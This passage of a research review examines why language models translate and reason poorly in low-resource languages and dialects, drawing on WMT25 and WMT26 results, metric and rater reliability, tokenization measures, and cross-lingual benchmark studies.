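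The same thing happens between varieties of one language. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) estimates that 60% of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in most writing. Raters were told to give such translations a zero. Half of the 18 systems averaged less than 4 points.

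An average score can therefore be misleading. Gemini's 60.6 in Egyptian Arabic could come from mediocre work throughout, or from writing about a quarter of the passages in the wrong variety and scoring 80 on each of the rest. A user would need to fix these two problems differently.

Wrong-variety output could also distort a study of cultural steering. If a prompt mentions a supervisor in Cairo, a model that had been writing Modern Standard Arabic might switch to Egyptian, and its score could rise from 0 to 80 without any change in politeness. Researchers would have to separate the effect of variety from that of politeness, for example by naming the variety in the plain prompt too.

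Models can also fail to write the target language by copying the source text, but this seems to depend heavily on the model. Kocmi and colleagues found it particularly in two small models, Command R7B and EuroLLM-9B, which copied large parts of the English text and sometimes mixed them with text in the correct language.

The other three failures also occur in high-resource languages. Almaghout and colleagues list the types of error that professionals marked in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from 2023. Mistranslation was the most common, followed by awkward phrasing and grammar. Omissions were less common, and additions less common still. Untranslated text and passages that did not count as translations were near the bottom of the list. GPT-4.5's "failure to check" in the Japanese deadline email is an example of invented content in a high-resource language.

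The WMT25 ratings are poor evidence on whether omission, invention and wrong meanings are all more frequent in low-resource languages, though it is plausible that they are. In most translation directions, raters recorded how serious each error was and whether text was missing, but not the type of error. They rarely agreed even about missing text. Almaghout and colleagues compared pairs of ratings using the F1 score, which is 1 when two raters mark exactly the same errors and 0 when none match, and found a score of 0.20 for missing text.

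Fluent mistranslations may also be more extreme in rare languages. Alastruey and colleagues warn that many systems can produce text that looks fluent but is unintelligible or has nothing to do with the target language. In German, by contrast, a mistranslation usually affects a word or phrase, and the rest of the sentence helps readers notice it.

### Automatic metrics and model judges

Automatic metrics can miss such failures. The WMT25 organisers first ranked systems by a combination of automatic scores, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in Egyptian Arabic. Human raters then gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal, which may have taught it to score well without translating better. Metrics that don't check whether the output is in the target language would also have rewarded accurate translations into Modern Standard Arabic.

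Copied text is less of a problem for at least one metric. Kocmi and colleagues tested CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Human translations scored 0.55, and English source text copied as the translation scored 0.23. The first half of the source joined to the second half of a human translation scored 0.38, about the same as half a translation on its own.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, because nobody had shown that the trained metrics worked for these languages. But chrF++ compares each output with a human reference translation, and raters gave the human Maasai translations only 9.6. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked Gemini behind at least seven other systems, while the raters ranked it first. Because the metric and the raters disagreed so much, neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a model.

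Trained metrics have trouble in high-resource languages too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human rankings of eight translations per text, using about 200 WMT25 texts for each of English to Chinese and English to Russian. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The best traditional metric scored 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. The best language models, which compared translations two at a time, scored 0.23 and 0.31.

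Developers have started to use language models to judge translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on Cohere's own translation model, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score translations because older metrics no longer matched human ratings well. The paper also describes an older test set, WMT24++, as mostly solved by the best systems. Comparing models on such easy texts could make them look more alike than they are.

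Model judges also have a serious weakness in rating translations into less common language varieties. Almaghout and colleagues had four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) rate the WMT25 translations, with instructions to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. The models still gave high scores to translations in Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, because the translations were otherwise accurate. Replacing human raters with these judges would have hidden this error, which was the most common one in that translation direction.

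Developers often can't check an automatic evaluator in a low-resource language either. In *Pterodactyl* (2026), a team wanted to test an evaluator it had built on translation from English to Northern Sámi, but no one on the team spoke Northern Sámi. They took 2,000 text segments, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with random omissions, extra words, punctuation errors and pieces of the source text. The team acknowledges that this is far from equivalent to real data. An evaluator that can spot a random extra word might still miss a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

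### Agreement among human raters

Human ratings are the standard for judging metrics, but raters often disagree with each other. Almaghout and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if their scores were matched at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was below that for nearly all the WMT25 directions and was particularly low for Maasai.

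Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between the scores that different raters gave the same passages. Agreement was low for Maasai (0.17), but also for Chinese (0.23) and Japanese (0.28), so low agreement is not specific to low-resource languages. It was higher for Bhojpuri (0.85) and Egyptian Arabic (0.96).

One reason is that agreement depends on how much the translations differ in quality. Raters agree easily when many translations are in the wrong variety, but can disagree only about details when nearly all are good, as in Chinese. For example, suppose that all raters give the same 60% of translations a zero. The rest have a true average quality of 85 with a standard deviation of 10, and each rater's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between two raters is then 0.31 on the good translations alone but 0.95 on the whole set. The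 very high figure for Egyptian Arabic may therefore mean only that raters recognised the variety, not that they agreed about subtler qualities such as politeness.

Noisy ratings also limit how well any metric can appear to perform. If two raters' scores correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, the highest correlation a perfect metric could have with their average is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

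This limit is 0.96 for Bhojpuri, 0.61 for Chinese and 0.54 for Maasai. Noise in the human ratings therefore explains part of the poor performance that Wu and colleagues found in Chinese. It cannot explain all of it, since the best language models did much better than the metrics when measured against the same ratings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human raters significantly less than the raters agreed with each other in 20 of the 44 combinations of translation direction and text type, and significantly more in 8. GPT-OSS-120B did worse, agreeing significantly less in 32 combinations and significantly more in 3. In Bhojpuri, the raters agreed with each other much more than with the models for every text type. The Bhojpuri results are a better reason to distrust model judges than the Maasai results, because the Maasai raters did not agree among themselves.

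Good raters are hard to find for some languages. The WMT25 raters for Icelandic were paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience, while the four for Maasai came from a crowdsourcing platform. Alastruey and colleagues point out that older speakers of a threatened language often know it well but may not know English, while younger speakers often know English but are less fluent in the threatened language. The researchers therefore sometimes use another language in place of English, such as Spanish for the Mayan language K'iche'.

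Raters can also exaggerate a failure. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and some systems wrote almost entirely in Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. This was a real failure, but most Serbian readers switch easily between the two alphabets and could still understand the translations. Some WMT25 raters marked every word of such passages as an error, and their scores ranged from 10 to 90. A researcher who re-rated a sample thought the raters might have underrated UvA-MT for this reason.

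In a separate test by Almaghout and colleagues, two rounds of human ratings for English to Hindi and English to Thai translation had almost no agreement or negative agreement. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests a problem with one of the rounds. Models that are not reliable enough to replace raters may therefore still help researchers find ratings that need checking.

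### Changes in the 2026 evaluation

For the next round, WMT (2026) added translation from English into Northern Sámi and into Ladin and Ligurian, two languages of northern Italy. The organisers planned to have people evaluate nearly all systems, not just those selected by automatic scores. This should prevent a weak metric from excluding a good system. They also planned contrastive evaluation, in which raters compare translations of the same text. Earlier research cited by Almaghout and colleagues found that raters agree more when they assess two translations together. However, raters can judge one Northern Sámi translation better than another even if neither is usable.

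The same limit applies to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranked the 2026 systems automatically in 21 directions. GPT 5.5 and two specialised translation systems, Wayfinder and Lumen, were consistently near the top, and small open models such as GPT OSS 20B and Qwen 3.5-9B were near the bottom. Translations that people had edited had the best average rank, while those that people wrote from scratch came 13th on average. The edited translations may have been better, or the evaluator may have been biased towards polished text.

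The 2026 plans also came closer to testing cultural steering than earlier rounds had. The organisers intended to attach instructions to the texts, possibly including whether to use a formal or informal voice, and to count ignored instructions as translation errors. The results could show which systems can control formality in languages like Ladin, but measuring the effect of steering would also require running the systems without the instructions.

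## Statistical explanations of weak performance in low-resource languages

The WMT ratings show that models can fail badly in one low-resource language and do well in another, but not why. To find the reason, several teams have collected scores for many models and languages and looked for factors that correlate with low scores. A reliable predictor would let developers estimate how well a model handles Khmer before hiring Khmer raters.

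### Token activation rate

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had 15 models translate 3,000 passages in each of 22 directions. The models included general language models, systems built only to translate, and Google Translate. Twelve directions had English as the source or target, including Khmer to English and both directions between English and Tamil. The other ten, such as Arabic to Hebrew, did not involve English.

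The researchers propose a measure called token activation rate. A tokenizer has one fixed vocabulary of tokens for all languages, and the rate is the share of that vocabulary that appears in a sample of text in one language:

$$\text{TAR}(l, m) = \frac{\text{number of different tokens in a sample of language } l}{\text{size of model } m\text{'s vocabulary}}$$

Qwen3-4B has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, of which 2,469 (1.63%) appear in the Arabic side of the 3,000 Arabic-to-Hebrew passages. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew text used a small share of the vocabulary in nearly every model.

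A tokenizer's vocabulary usually includes common strings of characters as single tokens. A language with little training text has few such tokens, so the tokenizer splits its words into short pieces. A low average number of characters per token should therefore indicate that the model was trained on little text in that language.

For each direction, Qian and Scherrer added the rates of the source and target languages and correlated the sum with COMET scores. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary chat mode, where it was 0.32. With only 22 directions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

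In the DeepSeek exception, a single direction, Arabic to Hebrew, was enough to make the correlation significant. The same model in its reasoning mode reached 0.47, although the tokenizer and therefore the activation rates were the same. Nearly all of the change comes from Arabic to Hebrew, where COMET was 0.787 in chat mode and 0.668 in reasoning mode. No other direction changed by more than 0.012.

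Translations between more distant languages also tended to score lower. Qian and Scherrer used several distance measures from URIEL, a database of language features. Grammatical distance correlated with COMET scores at −0.18 to −0.59, depending on the model, and a broader measure that also includes sounds correlated at −0.35 to −0.57. Distance might explain why Chinese to French scored lower than French to Italian, even though all three languages have plenty of text.

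### Problems with comparing directions

The passages for different translation directions came from different collections, which offers a simpler explanation for many of the low scores. All the passages translated into or out of English came from a 2020 WMT competition. Of the other ten directions, six used TED talks, three used Swiss government texts, and Korean to Chinese had its own collection. The table shows average COMET scores by source, calculated from the published results.

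| Model | With English (12 directions) | TED talks (6) | Swiss government (3) | Korean to Chinese (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Qian and Scherrer report that directions without English score lower, but only the TED directions score much lower. DeepSeek scored 0.72 from Russian to French, two high-resource languages, but 0.82 from Khmer to English. Most TED talks are in English, so the Russian and French texts are probably both volunteer translations of an English talk. The two may not match closely, so a good translation of the Russian could differ a lot from the French reference.

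COMET may also give translations of equal quality lower scores in some languages than in others. DeepSeek scored higher from English to Tamil (0.895) than from German to English (0.869), but its Tamil is unlikely to be better than its English.

The activation rate is only a rough measure of how much training data a language had. The researchers checked it on two models whose developers had published each language's share of the training data. Across ten languages per model, the rank correlation between these shares and the activation rates was 0.77 for BLOOMZ and 0.67 for EuroLLM. But French and Gujarati had almost the same activation rate in BLOOMZ (2.56% and 2.30%), although French made up 12.94% of the training data and Gujarati only 0.07%. Chinese had a higher rate than English (4.17% and 3.63%) with about half as much data, probably because Chinese writing uses thousands of different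 characters.

The shares listed for EuroLLM also add up to 113.5%, so at least one of them is wrong. The error is probably in the figure for English, and correcting it would not change the rank correlation as long as English remained the most common language.

Tokenization also can't explain differences between models that share a tokenizer. Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B have the same vocabulary, so their activation rates for Tamil are identical, but their COMET scores for English-to-Tamil translation were 0.67 and 0.86. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that their results are correlations and do not establish a cause.

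### Reasoning before translating

Qian and Scherrer asked whether writing out reasoning before translating makes up for a low activation rate. Four models that do this tended to write longer reasoning when the target language had a lower rate, but the correlation was only −0.26, and it was −0.30 in a repeat with two other models. The rate therefore explains less than a tenth of the variation in length.

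The benefit of longer reasoning depended on the model. The researchers compared each reasoning model with a version that translates directly. For Qwen3-4B, the gain in COMET score was larger where the model reasoned more (*r* = 0.79). Reasoning raised the score by 0.10 from English to Tamil and by 0.05 from English to Czech, but lowered it by 0.01 from Khmer to English. For OLMo 3 and K2, the correlation was close to zero.

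Arabic to Hebrew probably also explains the correlation of −0.98 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which seems to show that long reasoning did great harm. It was the only direction in which the score changed much, so the correlation can be this strong only if the model also reasoned far longer there than anywhere else. The score may have dropped there because the model wrote in the wrong language more often, which it did for 1.9% of all passages in reasoning mode and 0.4% in chat mode. If all the extra cases were in Arabic to Hebrew, they would make up a third of the translations in that direction.

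### Agreement on which languages are hard

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay and colleagues compared seven open models on 15 benchmarks that together cover 63 languages. Nine benchmarks tested knowledge and understanding, and six tested reasoning. They first asked whether the models perform poorly in the same languages.

They measured this with Kendall's *W*. Each of *m* models ranks *k* languages from its best to its worst, and *R*ᵢ is the sum of the ranks that language *i* receives:

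$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(k^3 - k)}$$

If all the models rank the languages identically, the languages' rank sums are as far apart as possible and *W* is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and *W* is close to 0. Suppose three models all rank English first, Hindi second and Khmer third. The sums are 3, 6 and 9, and *W* is 1. If one model swaps English and Hindi, the sums become 4, 5 and 9, and *W* falls to 0.78.

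The median *W* was about 0.75, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.7 between pairs of models. The highest value was 0.91, on knowledge questions in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet. The lowest was 0.31, on a test of everyday cause and effect, where the average correlation between pairs of models was about 0.2.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the Khmer version of a benchmark contains badly translated questions, every model will do worse in Khmer. The same problem affects three other benchmarks, two on translation and one on summarisation, where *W* was between 0.73 and 0.82. Uppadhyay and colleagues scored these by character overlap with a reference, which can give lower scores in some languages than in others for translations of equal quality.

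*W* also does not measure how far each model's scores fall. The table shows each model's average score by resource tier, from tier 1 (fewest resources) to tier 5 (only English in these data).

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.513 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.646 | 0.694 | 0.808 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.747 |
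| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.361 | 0.413 | 0.498 | 0.669 | 0.735 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.459 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 0.288 | 0.371 | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.658 |
| Sarvam-30B | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.320 | 0.350 | 0.448 |

Nearly every model does better with each higher tier, but models that tie in English can score very differently in other languages. Qwen3.5-122B and Aya Expanse 32B both score 0.81 in English but 0.62 and 0.48, respectively, in tier 2. Sarvam-105B and Qwen3.5-4B are about equal in English but 15 points apart in tier 1. The benchmarks don't all cover the same languages, so comparing two models within a tier is safer than comparing tiers.

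### Similarity to English inside the model

Uppadhyay and colleagues then tried to explain the differences in scores between languages. With the model and benchmark held constant, a typical language was 8 to 9 points above or below the average. They added each language's resource tier, script, family and distance from English to their regression. These features accounted for 79% of the variance between languages on the understanding tests and 92% on the reasoning tests.

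Those percentages may be too high. Many script and family categories contain only a few languages, so the regression can fit individual languages closely without revealing a general rule. This problem was extreme in the translation and summarisation data, where nine of the ten scripts were each used by only one language, and the researchers excluded those data from this part of the analysis.

As a check, they trained a different kind of statistical model and used it to predict benchmark scores for languages whose results on that benchmark it had not seen. Its typical error was 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. The model could still learn about a language from that language's scores on other benchmarks, so predicting scores for an entirely new language would be harder.

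The strongest single predictor was how similarly a model represents a language and English. The researchers ran English sentences and their translations through each model and recorded its middle-layer activations. They measured how closely the similarities among the English sentences matched those among their translations. When this match was one standard deviation closer, scores were 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning, and the overlap score in the translation and summarisation data was 5.3 points higher.

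More Khmer training text could both make a model's Khmer activations more like its English ones and raise its Khmer scores, so this result does not prove that increasing the similarity would improve the model's Khmer. The effect of a language's resource tier shrank by about a third to two fifths when similarity was included in the regression, so tier and similarity partly capture the same thing.

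Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, had no clear effect on average, but its effect differed between models by about 6 points in either direction on the reasoning tests. Splitting a language into many tokens may therefore be a problem for one model but not for another. This is hard to reconcile with a single token-based rule like the one Qian and Scherrer suggest.

### The same problems in 15 languages

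Comparing languages is easier when every language has the same test. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 school mathematics problems, which native speakers translated into 14 other languages, including Icelandic, Estonian and Marathi, adapting details such as currencies and units. Software then changed the names and numbers to produce 20 versions of each problem in each language, 30,000 in all. Memorising the published problems would therefore help a model less.

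The researchers estimated how several factors change the log-odds of a correct answer. Increasing model size by one standard deviation added 1.88 (1.77 in the paper's abstract), which would raise a 50% chance to 87%. The same increase in a language's resources, measured by its number of web pages, added 0.77, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. Greater grammatical distance from English subtracted 0.25, which would lower a 50% chance to 44%. Written reasoning also raised the odds of a correct answer.

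Resources mattered less in larger models. The coefficient for resources is 0.77 for a model of average size, 0.50 for one a standard deviation larger, and 1.04 for one a standard deviation smaller. Performance is therefore likely to drop more in a small model than in a large one between Japanese and a low-resource language. Larger size did not reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar is very different from that of English. But distance from English was closely correlated with tokenizer fertility (*r* = 0.8), so the study does not show whether grammar or tokenization was responsible.

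The gap between languages also grew as models worked through a problem. The coefficient for resources was 0.32 for picking out the right numbers, 0.45 for intermediate calculations and 0.77 for the final answer. Models missed some answers because they didn't follow instructions. They used the requested answer format 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi.

That last result matters for cultural steering because a cultural prompt is also an instruction. The prompts were in the same language as the problems, so models may have followed the Marathi prompts less well because they understood them less well. Writing the instructions in English and asking only for the translation in Marathi would avoid that problem, but the model would still need to write good Marathi.

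### Changing a possible cause

Qian and Scherrer, Uppadhyay and colleagues, and Enevoldsen and colleagues all compare existing models. To show that a tokenizer or a lack of data causes weak results, researchers would have to train models that differ only in that respect.

Enevoldsen and colleagues offer a rough substitute, using models whose developers disclose their training data. English makes up about 90% of the data for the OLMo models, and on average OLMo 2 scored 42 points higher in English than in the other languages, while OLMo 3 scored 25 points higher. EuroLLM, with about 50% English, scored 7 points higher, and Apertus, with about 40%, scored 21 points lower. This fits the idea that the mix of languages in training matters. However, the gap differs by 17 points between the two OLMo generations, although their shares of English are similar. Apertus-70B also solved only 23% of the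 English problems, compared with the 75% expected for its size, which may be a fault in that model.

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a sharper test. If a model translates by converting the source text into internal features that all languages share, it doesn't need separate machinery for each language pair. A model that already handles English well should then get much of the same improvement from ordinary Khmer text as from Khmer texts with English translations. This would help low-resource languages, since untranslated text is much easier to find. Ordinary Khmer letters and emails would also contain examples of Khmer etiquette.

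Changing the prompt is an option that takes less compute. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) worked with Konkani, a language of western India, and Tunisian Arabic. They gave two models an English sentence, alone or with one or a few similar sentences and their translations. In a third condition, the prompt also included translations into a related language with more resources, Marathi for Konkani and Modern Standard Arabic for Tunisian Arabic. The table shows chrF++ scores.

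| Target language | Model | Sentence alone | With examples | With examples and related language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konkani | Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | 1.3 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| Konkani | TowerInstruct (7B) | 0.7 | 21.3 | 17.7 |
| Tunisian Arabic | Hermes 2 Pro (8B) | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Tunisian Arabic | TowerInstruct (7B) | 17.6 | 20.7 | 20.6 |

The examples made a very large difference in Konkani but little in Tunisian Arabic. Without them, both models often wrote in better-known languages such as Marathi or Hindi instead. A few examples were enough to show the models which language and script to use, but could hardly have taught them Konkani. The last two columns give the scores for whichever number of examples worked best, so they slightly overstate how well these prompts would work in practice.

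Adding the related language produced no significant improvement in any of the 11 comparisons with the same number of examples. Adding Marathi lowered chrF++ in all four Konkani comparisons that included examples. In three of them, the score was lower in nearly every random resample of the test sentences, so Marathi probably did slight harm. This happened although the prompts contained a Marathi translation of the sentence, taken from the dataset, which a real user would rarely have.

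As with Egyptian Arabic, researchers could mistake a switch to the right language for an effect of cultural steering. An instructional prompt that lists polite Konkani phrases might help simply by giving the model examples of Konkani. Researchers could check this by adding unrelated Konkani phrases to the plain prompt.

### The translation barrier

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, suggest that a model may work out an answer internally and then fail to express it in the target language. They tested this by having Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, for 108 language pairs.

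They examined the models' intermediate layers with a method called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into a token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what the model would write if it stopped there. For instance, when asked to translate the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi, a model might produce the English word "cat" in a middle layer and a wrong Marathi word at the end.

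The researchers counted a failure as a translation failure if an earlier layer had produced the right word in any language except the source:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{words right at an earlier layer} - \text{words right at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

If a model gets 75 of 100 words right at an earlier layer but only 40 at the end, then 35 of its 60 final errors, or 58%, were right earlier. The measured share averaged 59% for Llama and 50% for Aya. It was highest for low-resource target languages and reached 91% for Llama from Spanish to Marathi.

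This probably overstates the barrier. A word counts as correct internally if it appears in any of several layers in any of 35 languages, while the final answer is a single attempt in one language. The list of acceptable translations came from Google Translate, so a correct Marathi synonym missing from the list counted as a failure. Translating single words also involves no grammar or politeness, and Bafna and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for whole sentences.

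The source language also made a difference. Both models did badly with Telugu words as input. Aya found the right meaning internally only 25% of the time, and just 18% of its failures were translation failures, compared with 52% of Llama's. Aya mostly failed to find the meaning, while Llama's failures were split about evenly between finding the meaning and writing the translation, so a remedy that works for one model may not work for the other.

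*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that most of the gap on reasoning problems came from failures to understand the question. Removing those failures raised accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0% on one set of mathematics problems. This doesn't contradict the translation barrier, because the answer to a mathematics problem is a number and requires little writing, while translation into Khmer depends much more on writing.

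Some of the lost ability can be recovered without new training. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) identified internal features that were active when a model solved problems in a high-resource language but failed in a low-resource one. Adding those features with a steering vector closed 25% to 33% of the gap in two models and four low-resource languages. The remaining gap may reflect knowledge that the models lack or that this method did not reach.

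About 49% of the correct words that Bafna and colleagues found in Llama's middle layers were English, compared with 31% in Aya's, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. This fits the finding that models do better in languages they represent much as they represent English. Politeness could be a particular problem because English has no equivalent for many Khmer or Japanese honorifics. A model that works mainly with English-like concepts may therefore not determine the level of deference before it starts generating text.

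A larger model may have less trouble expressing a meaning it has already found. On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the right meaning about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but expressed it correctly more often. Most of the 70B model's failures still occurred in expressing the meaning.

### Shared and model-specific failures

Languages rank in largely the same order of difficulty across models, but each model has its own exceptions. In the mathematics study, resources and distance from English explained 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance in how individual models deviated from this pattern. Enevoldsen and colleagues could predict a new language's average difficulty to within 3.2 points, but the typical error for a single model in that language was 6.0 points.

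Qian and Scherrer's translation scores show the same thing. Every model translated the same passages, so comparing models within one translation direction avoids the problems with the texts and with COMET.

| Model | English to German | English to Tamil | Tamil to English | Khmer to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
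| Tower-Plus 72B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Gemma, Aya and Tower-Plus are practically tied in German, but Tower-Plus is far behind when translating into Tamil, and Aya is far behind when translating from Khmer. Tower-Plus trails Gemma by 0.30 from English to Tamil but by only 0.05 from Tamil to English, so it seems to process Tamil much better than it generates it. Any of these models might fail in a low-resource language, but we can't predict which one will from the language alone.

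The effect of a prompt also depended on the model. Qian and Scherrer tested a translation prompt with and without the words "and only output the target text". With the added words, the share of outputs that were in the right language and free of explanations rose from 0.3% to 96.8% for Gemma 3 27B and from 30% to 93% for Llama-3.2-3B. It stayed at 96.2% for Qwen3-4B, which already gave clean translations without them.

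Adding five randomly chosen example translations to the prompt also had uneven effects. Gemma's COMET scores hardly changed, but Qwen3-4B's average from English into other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.52. Qwen3-4B's scores fell most in some high-resource directions. German to English dropped from 0.86 to 0.47, while Tamil to English stayed at 0.83. Such a large drop in an easy direction suggests that the examples disrupted the form of the output rather than the model's knowledge of German. The effect of the examples depended on both the model and the language, which neither Gemma's results nor the Tamil results would have revealed.

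A small test in the target language can catch some of these exceptions. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added a model's results on ten problem templates, their typical error for that model and language fell from 6.0 points to 4.2. Ten emails would be enough to reveal that a model answers in the wrong language, but they would give a much rougher estimate of a steering effect, because people's ratings of politeness vary more than the marking of arithmetic problems.
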